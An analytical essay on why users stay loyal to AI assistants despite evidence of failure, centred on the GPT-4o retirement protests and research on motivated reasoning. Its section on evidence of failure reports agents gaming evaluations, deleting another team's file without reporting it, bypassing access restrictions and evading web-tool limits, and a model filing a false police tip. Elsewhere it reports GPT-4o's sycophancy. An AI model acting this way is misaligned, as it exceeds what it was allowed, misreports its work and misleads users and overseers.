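# User loyalty to AI assistants and resistance to evidence of their failures

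## What loyalty to an AI assistant is, and what counts as resisting evidence

AI assistants are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent answers. Companies sell some for general tasks (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) and others mainly for companionship (Replika, Character.AI). Some heavy users defend their assistant when others criticise it, and some grow fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, some users protested, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) links their reaction to emotional attachment.

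Why do loyal users defend a piece of software, and does their attachment make them slower to take in a safety warning, a correction, or a report that the product has failed? These questions are easy to confuse because arguing back can look like not listening. But users who dispute a warning are sometimes right, and users can also agree with every warning without changing what they do.

### Loyalty, attachment, trust and reliance

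Marketing scholars have argued about customer loyalty for more than sixty years without agreeing on a definition. Watson et al. (2015) point out that some studies look at attitudes and ignore behaviour, while others treat word of mouth as a stand-in for loyalty. *Whence Consumer Loyalty?* (Oliver, 1999) describes loyalty as "a deeply held commitment" to keep buying a preferred product even when circumstances and rival marketing encourage switching. The commitment matters because repeat buying alone is weak evidence of loyalty, since people also buy the same brand out of convenience or by accident.

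Many chatbot users may likewise be heavy users without being loyal to any assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that two thirds used ChatGPT, nearly half used Gemini, and people routinely used two or three assistants, choosing between them by task. Using two assistants doesn't rule out loyalty, though, since in Oliver's view a person can be loyal to a small set of brands. Loyalty to an AI assistant therefore means continuing to use it, prefer it and speak up for it when alternatives or criticism would give a reason to stop.

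Oliver also proposed that loyalty deepens in phases. A customer first believes that the product is better, then comes to like it, then intends to stay with it, and finally keeps buying out of inertia, despite obstacles. On this theory, a counterargument can change a customer's belief fairly directly but has more trouble changing what the customer likes. People suspect something similar of users who are attached to a chatbot. Oliver conceded, though, that hardly anyone had tested the scheme, and cited industry figures in which 65% to 85% of customers who said they were satisfied later left, so people can like a product and still leave it.

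Attachment is an emotional bond with the assistant. Researchers mostly measure it through self-report. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for example, people rate statements such as "I regard this AI as my emotional companion." The term comes from the psychologist John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. Later research described three components of the bond: seeking to be near the other person, turning to them for comfort under stress (a safe haven), and relying on them as a secure base. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots may fill these roles to some degree, but researchers disagree about whether that makes the bond the same as attachment between people. A few researchers have looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent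 impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the experimenters told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and ending the study immediately.

Trust is the belief that the assistant is reliable or well-meaning. Reliance is acting on its output, whether or not one claims to trust it. This distinction between attitude and behaviour goes back to the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages for people seeking health information, cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

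Imagine a paralegal called Dana who uses a general assistant at work and a companion chatbot at home. She tells colleagues that the work assistant is a confident liar, and she would swap it tomorrow for a cheaper one. Yet when a filing is due, she pastes its case summaries into the document without reading them. She talks to the companion most nights, has given it a name, and would be miserable to lose it. She has tried newer chatbots but still recommends this one to friends. When it mentions something about her medication, though, she looks it up. Dana relies heavily on an assistant she distrusts, while she is attached and loyal to a chatbot whose factual claims she always checks. An error is likely to hurt her at work, but a survey that asked only how she feels about "AI" would do little to reveal that.

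Some people do behave as Dana does at the office. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated AI's accuracy as weak and complained of invented facts and shallow reasoning, but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." They trusted human experts more but consulted them less.

### Four kinds of evidence that an assistant fails

Evidence of failure reaches users by different routes, and a person might reasonably respond to one and shrug at another.

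The most direct evidence of failure is an error the user sees, such as a wrong date or a deleted file. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which are assistants that can carry out tasks on a computer as well as talk. About 17% of the complaints concern destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, and people who post them are not a random sample of users, so the collection can't be used to estimate an error rate. It does show that many users notice failures and report them publicly.

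The familiar on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes gives no information about the particular answer a user is reading, so a user who already knows that chatbots err has nothing to revise. A correction saying that the dosage in that answer is wrong gives the user a reason to revise their view of it. Stronger warnings carry a risk, according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, because lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid the system altogether without making them better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

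Test results and companies' own disclosures cover failures that most users would never encounter. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by gaming the scoring or doing something off-limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

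Cheating rates vary widely between products. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported. Google's models alone range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon through 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone loyal to "Gemini" is therefore loyal to a brand whose models have very different records, and might reasonably respond to the tracker by switching to another Gemini model. The scenarios also test agents working on computer systems, so they have limited bearing on someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

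Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". A company's admission of something embarrassing is fairly credible, but its judgement of how serious the matter is deserves more caution.

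Finally, users hear about failures from press reports and lawsuits over harm to other people. One of Anthropic's cases became a news story within a day. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reported that on 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the tip mentioned a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The word "minimal" appeared in one account of the event, and grieving families in the other. Two readers could therefore form quite different opinions of Claude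 without either of them resisting evidence.

### Why defending a product is not yet resistance

Resisting evidence means changing one's belief or behaviour less than the evidence warrants, so disagreeing with a critic is not enough to count. The philosophers Glüer and Wikforss (2021), in *What is Knowledge Resistance?*, treat resistance as a kind of irrationality and argue that it must be judged against all the available evidence. In their example, a detective finds bloody fingerprints in the butler's pantry, then learns that the lord of the manor had a motive and a fake alibi. The detective can now decline to accuse the butler without ignoring any evidence. Similarly, a user who hears that an assistant gave someone bad advice, but has other grounds for thinking the story is garbled, may be weighing the evidence properly if they continue to trust the assistant.

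Simion (2024) argues that people have a duty to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, meaning that nothing else they know cancels it. Availability matters to researchers because if participants click past a warning without reading it, the study has measured inattention rather than resistance to evidence.

A user may also accept the criticism in full and keep using the assistant. Suppose an assistant saves Dana 20 minutes on each task, but she loses two hours whenever she fails to catch an error. She believes such errors occur in 5% of tasks, so she expects to lose 6 minutes per task to them and save 14 overall. A new report then persuades her that the true figure is 10%. Her expected loss doubles to 12 minutes, but she still saves 8. On these numbers, stopping would make sense only if she believed the error rate was above one in six. She has changed her belief as much as the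 report warrants, but someone who observed only whether she kept using the assistant would see no change.

Glüer and Wikforss note that people sometimes voice opinions they do not hold in order to show which side they are on, so a furious post in defence of a chatbot is weak evidence of what its author believes. They also note that some disputes are about values. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people with firm views on the death penalty kept them after reading invented evidence about its effect on crime. The participants may have reasoned badly, or they may have held views to which crime figures are irrelevant, such as that killing is always wrong. Similarly, a user who thinks adults should be free to take comfort where they find it could accept every fact about the risks of companion chatbots and still defend them.

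Resistance is therefore hard to demonstrate. In the cleanest design, researchers show people the assistant's wrong response to a question with a known answer, along with an accurate correction, and record who changes their mind. Comparing how attached and unattached users respond to the same evidence is also informative, but only if both groups started with similar experience of the product, since someone who has received a thousand good answers has reason to give less weight to one bad one.

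### What a study can measure

Studies of these users measure their opinion of the assistant, their intention to keep using it, and their behaviour. These outcomes can differ. For example, users who intend to quit may not do so. In an experiment in which participants made a decision before and after talking to an AI, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that giving the AI a warm manner did not significantly change how much participants relied on it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance.

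Behaviour is the outcome closest to harm, but it needs interpreting too. Counting how often people accept an assistant's advice doesn't show whether the advice was good, a problem that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds in common measures of reliance. Chat logs, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, record what a user typed next, but they mostly don't capture private beliefs or later decisions.

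Researchers often compare results across such different measures using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average. Suppose people rate an assistant out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the average rating is 60 among those who saw no warning and 56 among those who saw one. Then d is 4/20, or 0.2, which is small by convention. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the unwarned people rate the assistant above the warned group's average, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

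Whether attachment blunts warnings is a question about moderation, the case where one factor changes the size of another factor's effect. Suppose a warning lowers unattached users' rating from 60 to 50, and attached users' rating from 75 to 65. The attached users like the product more both before and after, yet the warning has worked equally well on both groups, and there is no moderation. If the attached users had dropped only from 75 to 71, there would be. Written as an equation:

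rating = a + b × warning + c × attachment + d × (warning × attachment)

Here c measures how much more attached users like the assistant, and the last coefficient (unrelated to Cohen's d) measures how differently the warning affects them. A survey showing that fond users are less critical is evidence about c but not about the last coefficient, which is also harder to estimate precisely. With equal numbers of attached and unattached users, its margin of error is twice that of the warning's average effect, so detecting a moderation as large as that average effect takes about four times as many participants. A study that finds no moderation may have been too small to detect it.

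### Four explanations

There are four main accounts of why people stay loyal to an assistant under criticism, and more than one may be true of the same person. On the identity account, the product has become part of how users see themselves, so they take criticism of it personally and judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The companion account holds that users are protecting a bond with something that comforts them and tends to agree with them. On the habit account, people who have used an assistant a lot stop checking its answers and so miss its errors, and affection has little to do with it. The last account is that loyal users are reasoning well, because they have seen the assistant succeed often enough that one more report of failure should not change their opinion much.

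## The protests over the retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users defending an AI assistant is the campaign to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026. Unlike typical fans of a brand, the campaigners loved the model but were furious with OpenAI. Many grieved in public. During the same months, families sued OpenAI over deaths they blamed on the model.

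### How OpenAI removed the model twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. Around that time, a user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize," according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima. The Journal reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which may help explain why people liked it so much and why it agreed with them so readily.

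On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Complaints filled r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum about the product, almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost workflows they relied on, and others said they had lost a friend. Users also protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Shortly before the launch, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", a passage the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog the day after GPT-5's release.

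Users who selected the restored model did not always get answers from it. In September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a public session in late October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some users really loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being.

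Three months later the company announced the final retirement. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement took effect on 13 February 2026. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that the latest fixed version there dates from November 2024, so it isn't the one ChatGPT users had been talking to.

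Campaigners called the 0.1% figure a manufactured statistic because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. They were right that this affects what the figure means, but it doesn't make the figure false. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so 0.1% is about 800,000 people, and the share among paying subscribers must have been higher.

People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also retired the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI left this out of its announcement, where it presented the model as superseded and little used. Anyone who read only the announcement saw no safety warning to accept or reject.

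### What the protesters wrote

The closest study of the first protest is by Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai collected the public English posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, which came to 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes for different kinds of dependence. About 27% of the posts expressed a bond with the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. No code fitted 59% of them. (The remaining 7% or so received a code that counted towards neither group.)

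Those who felt a bond often treated the model as an individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote, meaning that the companion could not survive a move to GPT-5. A creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and its sudden removal as a huge blow. The 13% figure for practical dependence overstates how many posts were about work, because one of Lai's codes in that category is for users who feel respected, remembered and understood by the assistant. Only 55 posts, under 4%, were coded for productivity.

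Lai also suspected that the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a collective campaign. To test this, Lai used software to search each post for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for the language of rights, such as "democracy" or "consent". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (margin of error 1.28 to 2.68). Words of grief and betrayal showed no clear difference between the two groups.

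Of the 31 posts that used coercive words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) also used rights language. Among the 41 posts that described the lost choice in milder terms, the rate was 14.6%, no higher than in the rest of the sample.

Lai's check against human readers also showed that the phrase search had caught only about a tenth of the posts in which they saw a loss of choice, so the comparison group included many posts on the same subject. Lai kept the two word lists separate, but the examples for lost choice include "removed without consent" and those for rights include "consent", so shared vocabulary may account for part of the link. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Lai presents the results only as associations, and cautions that people perform for an audience on social media and that the sample covers one language, one platform and nine days.

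The campaigners were less cautious about Lai's work. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), they cited it as proof that losing GPT-4o causes "neurological" bereavement and that people whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai studied only posts, so the work cannot show neurological effects. It also cannot show what makes people join, because every post in the sample already carried the protest hashtag. The campaigners plainly misread the evidence, but campaigners of every kind exaggerate research that favours them, so this tells us little about attachment in particular.

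Attachment looks more common in *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito's study of 150 posts from the first 48 hours, which found it in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito and a version of GPT-5 independently assigned each post to a single category, and Naito settled the 27 cases on which they disagreed. He attributes the gap between the languages to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture. That may be right, but he did not measure cultural outlook, and the two groups of users may differ in many other ways. Even the English figure is well above Lai's 27%, although most posts in both samples come from X in the same week, so the results depend a good deal on the search terms and coding rules.

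Naito argues that user attachment makes later safety updates commercially and politically damaging. OpenAI's retreat in August fits that argument. The study did not test whether the same users would have accepted the change if OpenAI had presented it as a safety measure.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 137,154 Reddit posts from December 2022 to November 2025, and is not limited to the hashtag. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and posts about using it for therapy or emotional support both began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues do not say that the model caused the rise, because OpenAI launched other features, including memory and a new voice mode, in the same months.

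They also found that attachment and therapy were mostly separate subjects. Of 2,926 posts about attachment and 2,253 about therapy, only 364 were about both. Excluding those, 6.6% of the attachment posts included complaints about a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of the therapy posts. This suggests that people who value the assistant's personality are quicker to notice when it changes.

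In the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 posts on the forum expressed frustration with a model version, anger at losing GPT-4o, or distress over missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, a high share for a kind of use that makes up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages, according to usage research that Dai and colleagues cite. The researchers detected no emotional element in more than two thirds of the complaints.

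Wu's study covers the campaign through its end, using 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship with the model, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute (a post could have two reasons). Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts.

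Attachment appears in fewer than half of the posts in all of these counts except Naito's Japanese sample. Yet supporters of GPT-5 often treated the whole protest as a symptom of loneliness. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes how they and Altman seemed to attribute complaints about performance and lost choice to emotional attachment. Some called the critics "people so lonely and unloved they turn to AI for companionship".

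### Grief and the Replika precedent

Some people grieved in forums about AI partners. "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5," wrote a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses. In the companion forums that *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined, posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations when GPT-5 was released, while posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69.

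People can grieve the loss of a product and still accept the evidence that it was harmful. Someone could mourn GPT-4o while believing that it was dangerous to other people, or even to themselves, just as a former smoker can badly miss cigarettes while fully accepting the health warning.

Users of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play. Research that Lai summarises found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) briefly describes a study of Replika users led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. Users were more satisfied with their relationship with Replika than with their close friendships, and only close family ranked higher. About 37% called it a "partner". After the update, users reported loss, betrayal and emotional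 harm. In both cases a company imposed the change on its users, so it is hard to separate sorrow over the companion from anger at having no say.

How a relationship ends may affect how long people fight to keep it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion communities, found that intense grief was associated with a strong tendency to treat the chatbot as a person, and that users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. GPT-4o's users had good reason to think this, because protest had already brought the model back once.

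### How protesters answered the reports of harm

Later in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They contended that GPT-4o's humanlike character and sycophancy had led to his death, Fortune (2025) reported. More lawsuits followed in November, when a lawyer for the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had designed the model "to emotionally entangle users", according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026, a California judge had ordered 13 suits to be consolidated. They involved suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o.

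The allegations were serious, but courts had not yet ruled on them. GPT-4o had also been the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would be involved in many such cases even if it were no riskier than its rivals. People could reasonably be concerned by the reports without knowing how large the risk was.

None of these four studies measured how the protesters responded to the lawsuits. Lai's and Naito's samples and the week of complaints examined by Dai and colleagues all end before the Raine lawsuit. Wu's sample runs long enough, but Wu did not code posts for what they said about the lawsuits. The nearest category, with 3,563 posts, or 13% of those that made a demand, covers objections to stigma, including the portrayal of users as addicted or delusional. However, a person can reject the label "delusional" without denying that the model harmed somebody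 else. Another 5,746 posts, or 21%, opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, including safety measures and switching models mid-conversation. The reasons that most often accompanied this demand were inadequate substitutes and a decline in the quality of answers.

Evidence of how the protesters answered the charge of harm therefore has to come from journalism and the movement's own statements. These sources show what kinds of reply people gave, but not how common each was.

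Some denied that there was much of a problem. According to the Journal, users compared the blame placed on GPT-4o to the old panic over violent video games. A Guardian article, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, reported that most members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regarded criticism of relationships with chatbots as a moral panic. In its press release, the #keep4o movement rejected the description of the model as "excessively flattering" or "emotionally dangerous", treated talk of "AI psychosis" as a way of silencing customers, and did not discuss the lawsuits. This reply comes closest to resisting evidence, particularly on flattery, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update for that fault. However, the press release may not reflect what the campaign's members privately believed.

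Others answered from their own experience. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and that thousands of people were "screaming" that they were alive because of it. A user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, that "for some, it was the only reason to smile after a difficult day." Such benefits are plausible. Fortune (2026) cited clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson, who thought some socially ostracised or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

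As evidence of these experiences, the movement cited an archive of more than 1,070 testimonials and a community survey of 604 people, in which only 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively. The respondents may well have been right about themselves, but a survey run by a campaign to save a product will mostly reach people who like the product, and it could not include anyone who had died. The movement also compared the size of the benefit to that of antidepressants, but supporting that comparison would require an experiment with a control group.

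Estrella's account and the Raines' can both be true. A model could save some people and endanger others, which is roughly what Altman said in October. Users' reports that GPT-4o helped them are good evidence against the claim that it was bad for everyone, but hardly anyone was making that claim.

A few replies accepted, at least implicitly, that there was some risk. The movement asked for a "Safety Waiver", which it did not define. Signing a waiver normally means acknowledging a danger and taking responsibility for it, so the request is hard to reconcile with the movement's insistence that the model was not dangerous. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI persona called Jayce, warned that removing GPT-4o could cause many users serious distress and might lead to suicides. A company weighing the retirement ought to have considered these possible consequences, but in warning of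 them Lampret also conceded much of what the critics were saying about dependence.

OpenAI defended itself by blaming the victim, or misuse. In November 2025, the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. It also argued that he had broken the terms of use and deliberately bypassed the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family disputes this account. None of the protesters the Journal quoted made a similar argument, nor did the movement in its press release.

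Keeman and Keeman tested a claim by the protesters that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each with GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the newer generation, averaged 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was better at avoiding risky advice (9.70 against 9.28) but worse at recognising a crisis (8.41 against 9.20). In a conversation with a fictional 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

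Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users had misdiagnosed what changed goes too far. An AI judge built by the first author's company did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check it against. Almost everything scores about 9 on the scale it used, so the scores could easily fail to reflect the humour and familiarity that people said they missed. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The result on crises is more troubling for people who defended the model from experience. Someone whose distress GPT-4o failed to detect might have felt that it had listened well, and would have had no reason to report a failure.

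## The view that users defend the product because it is part of their identity

Marketing researchers were studying people who defend products long before chatbots existed, and the identity account draws largely on their work.

Suppose a teacher called Marcus persuades his school to adopt an AI assistant. He runs the training sessions, and colleagues borrow his prompts. Being good with the assistant becomes one of the things he likes about himself. Then someone forwards him an article reporting that the assistant invents sources. The article doesn't mention Marcus, but it upsets him, because if the assistant is unreliable, he has been gullible and has misled his colleagues. He reads it looking for mistakes and finds that the journalist used the free version and asked only a dozen questions. Both objections are sound, so Marcus feels that he has judged the article fairly, even though he would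 never have counted the questions in an article that praised the assistant.

Marcus hasn't refused to read anything, and he believes everything he says. The identity account is persuasive because it explains how an intelligent person can resist evidence while feeling open-minded. It is true of real users only if an assistant becomes linked to their sense of self, criticism of the assistant threatens them for that reason, and the threat changes how they judge the criticism.

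### What it means for a brand to be part of someone

Park and colleagues (2010) defined brand attachment as "the strength of the bond connecting the brand with the self". *Corporate Crisis Communication and Brand Forgiveness* (Kerschbaumer, Kappel and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and the accompanying questionnaire. Some questions measure how far the brand is part of who respondents are and how personally connected to it they feel. Others measure how readily thoughts and feelings about the brand come to mind, because a bond that someone rarely thinks about is unlikely to affect what they do. A person can think highly of a brand and still score close to zero, as most owners of a good dishwasher probably would.

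Other questionnaires put more weight on emotion. *When negative news fails to deter* (Xue, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adapts an older one for Toyota customers, with statements such as "I love Toyota very much" and "I feel very dependent on Toyota." People could agree with both without seeing the car as part of who they are. Much of the research on AI has the same limitation. Someone who agrees that an AI is their "emotional companion" is describing a bond with something separate from themselves, so a high score is weak evidence for the identity account.

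### Criticism as a threat to the self

People normally give bad news about a product more weight than good news. Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava (2000), in *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*, ran three studies of how people respond to bad news about a brand they already like. The first two showed that committed customers argue against negative information as they read it, and that it lowers their opinion less than it lowers other customers' opinions. In the third, they used this result to test how companies should respond to bad publicity.

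Committed customers have usually had good experiences with the brand, which may give them better grounds for doubting criticism of it. Arguing against the criticism therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they are protecting their self-image. To support the identity account, researchers need to remove the threat to the self without changing what customers know about the brand.

Cheng, White and Chaplin (2012) gave people negative information about a brand and compared those who felt closely connected to it with those who did not. The connected customers responded much as people do to a personal failure, and they kept rating the brand highly. But when they also completed an unrelated self-affirmation exercise, they lowered their ratings as much as the unconnected customers did, as Gizmodo Australia reported.

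Self-affirmation means turning one's attention to something else one values, such as a friendship, a skill or a principle. The idea came from experiments on people whose self-esteem had been hurt. *Internal and external self-affirmation resources* describes how some of them felt better after thinking about their values and no longer needed to rationalise what had happened.

*When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat to the Self* (Lisjak, Lee and Gardner, 2012) reported a similar pattern the same year. In its four studies, people who identified with a brand, such as Starbucks, responded to a threat to it as they would to a threat to themselves. According to Van Camp, in *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*, participants with low self-esteem who liked Starbucks rated it more favourably after reading a critical editorial about it (psychologists dispute how often criticism backfires like this). Lisjak,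 Lee and Gardner also let students at Northwestern University rate their own university's students and staff against those of another university. Students with low self-esteem rated their own university's higher, and then stopped defending Starbucks.

This result is the best evidence for the identity account. Thinking about one's values or university provides no information about a coffee chain. If customers had defended the brand only because they had good reasons to, they should still have had those reasons after the exercise. An affirmation exercise might work in other ways, perhaps by improving people's mood or making them more willing to accept whatever they have just read. But customers' experience of the brand alone does not easily explain the result.

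It is less clear how many people would react like this. Tiffany White, one of the researchers behind the 2012 brand-failure study, thinks that "pretty much everyone" has some connection of this kind, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research: Brand-conscious consumers take bad news to heart*. But defending the brand seems to require more than a connection. In Lisjak and colleagues' studies, only people with low implicit self-esteem (automatic feelings about oneself, inferred from indirect tasks) did it, and only when something had made them think about themselves. *Consumer reactions to attacks against cherished brands* (Cheng and Toung, 2024) reports three studies with invented scenarios, some of which encouraged participants to feel that a brand was theirs. These participants said they were more likely to buy from it when others criticised it. Feeling that the brand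 was theirs made criticism more threatening to people who cared most about their relationships with others, but made no difference to how threatened people felt if they cared most about their own goals.

White also told the news bureau that people who can affirm themselves in other ways are "not defensive at all", but other research suggests that this is too strong. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a paper on public service announcements, cites evidence that affirmation fails when the affirmed value matters less to someone than the threatened one. If Marcus has built his career around an AI assistant, thinking about his tennis is unlikely to make him less defensive about the assistant's failures.

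### Finding fault with the evidence

The last step in Marcus's story is motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, describes how people who want to reach a certain conclusion search their memories for facts that support it and apply whichever standards of proof favour it, while believing that they are being objective. In one of Kunda's experiments, participants read an article warning that caffeine could cause disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, heavy and light consumers found it about equally convincing. The men knew as much about coffee as the women, so the women's doubts must have come from something other than experience.

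Kunda also argued that motivated reasoning has a limit, because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that they think would persuade an impartial observer.

Such a justification is often easy to find when the evidence is about AI assistants. A user who watches an assistant delete the wrong file can't easily deny that it happened. But a user who reads about it happening to someone else can suspect that the person gave bad instructions, or that the company has since fixed the fault. Some of these suspicions will be right. A Gemini user who hears about the older Google model's cheating rate can truthfully reply that a newer one does far better. If Kunda is right, loyal users should mostly admit the errors they see themselves and dispute statistics, lawsuits and news stories.

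Knowing more about a subject may make the problem worse. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked students to rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and told them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections, and tended to choose their own side's arguments when they could pick what to read. These biases were largest among students who had strong opinions or knew a lot about politics. By analogy, the most expert AI users could be the best at explaining failures away, though they would also be the best at recognising a bad test.

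Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, studied people who play video games, a group that more closely resembles AI enthusiasts. In the first of their three studies, 84 regular players in Germany rated statements such as "When somebody criticizes gamers, it feels like a personal insult." Players who identified strongly with other gamers were more likely to report posting comments against research that linked violent games to aggression. In the second study, the researchers analysed the comments themselves. Strongly identified gamers were more likely than other gamers to attack a study's methods, but only when its findings were threatening.

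The gamers may have been right about the methods, since scientists also disagreed about this research. But looking for flaws only in unwelcome studies is a bias even when the flaws are real. Some defenders of GPT-4o dismissed reports of harm by comparing them to the panic over violent video games. If they had this research in mind, they chose a case in which players had a motive to judge the research weak and some scientists shared that judgment.

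In the third study by Nauroth and colleagues, identification with gamers stopped predicting hostile comments when gamers had affirmed the good qualities of gamers as a group, but not when they had affirmed themselves as individuals. The gamers seem to have been protecting the group's reputation more than their own. Members of a forum such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI might react the same way, but someone who uses a chatbot alone and never discusses it has no group to protect.

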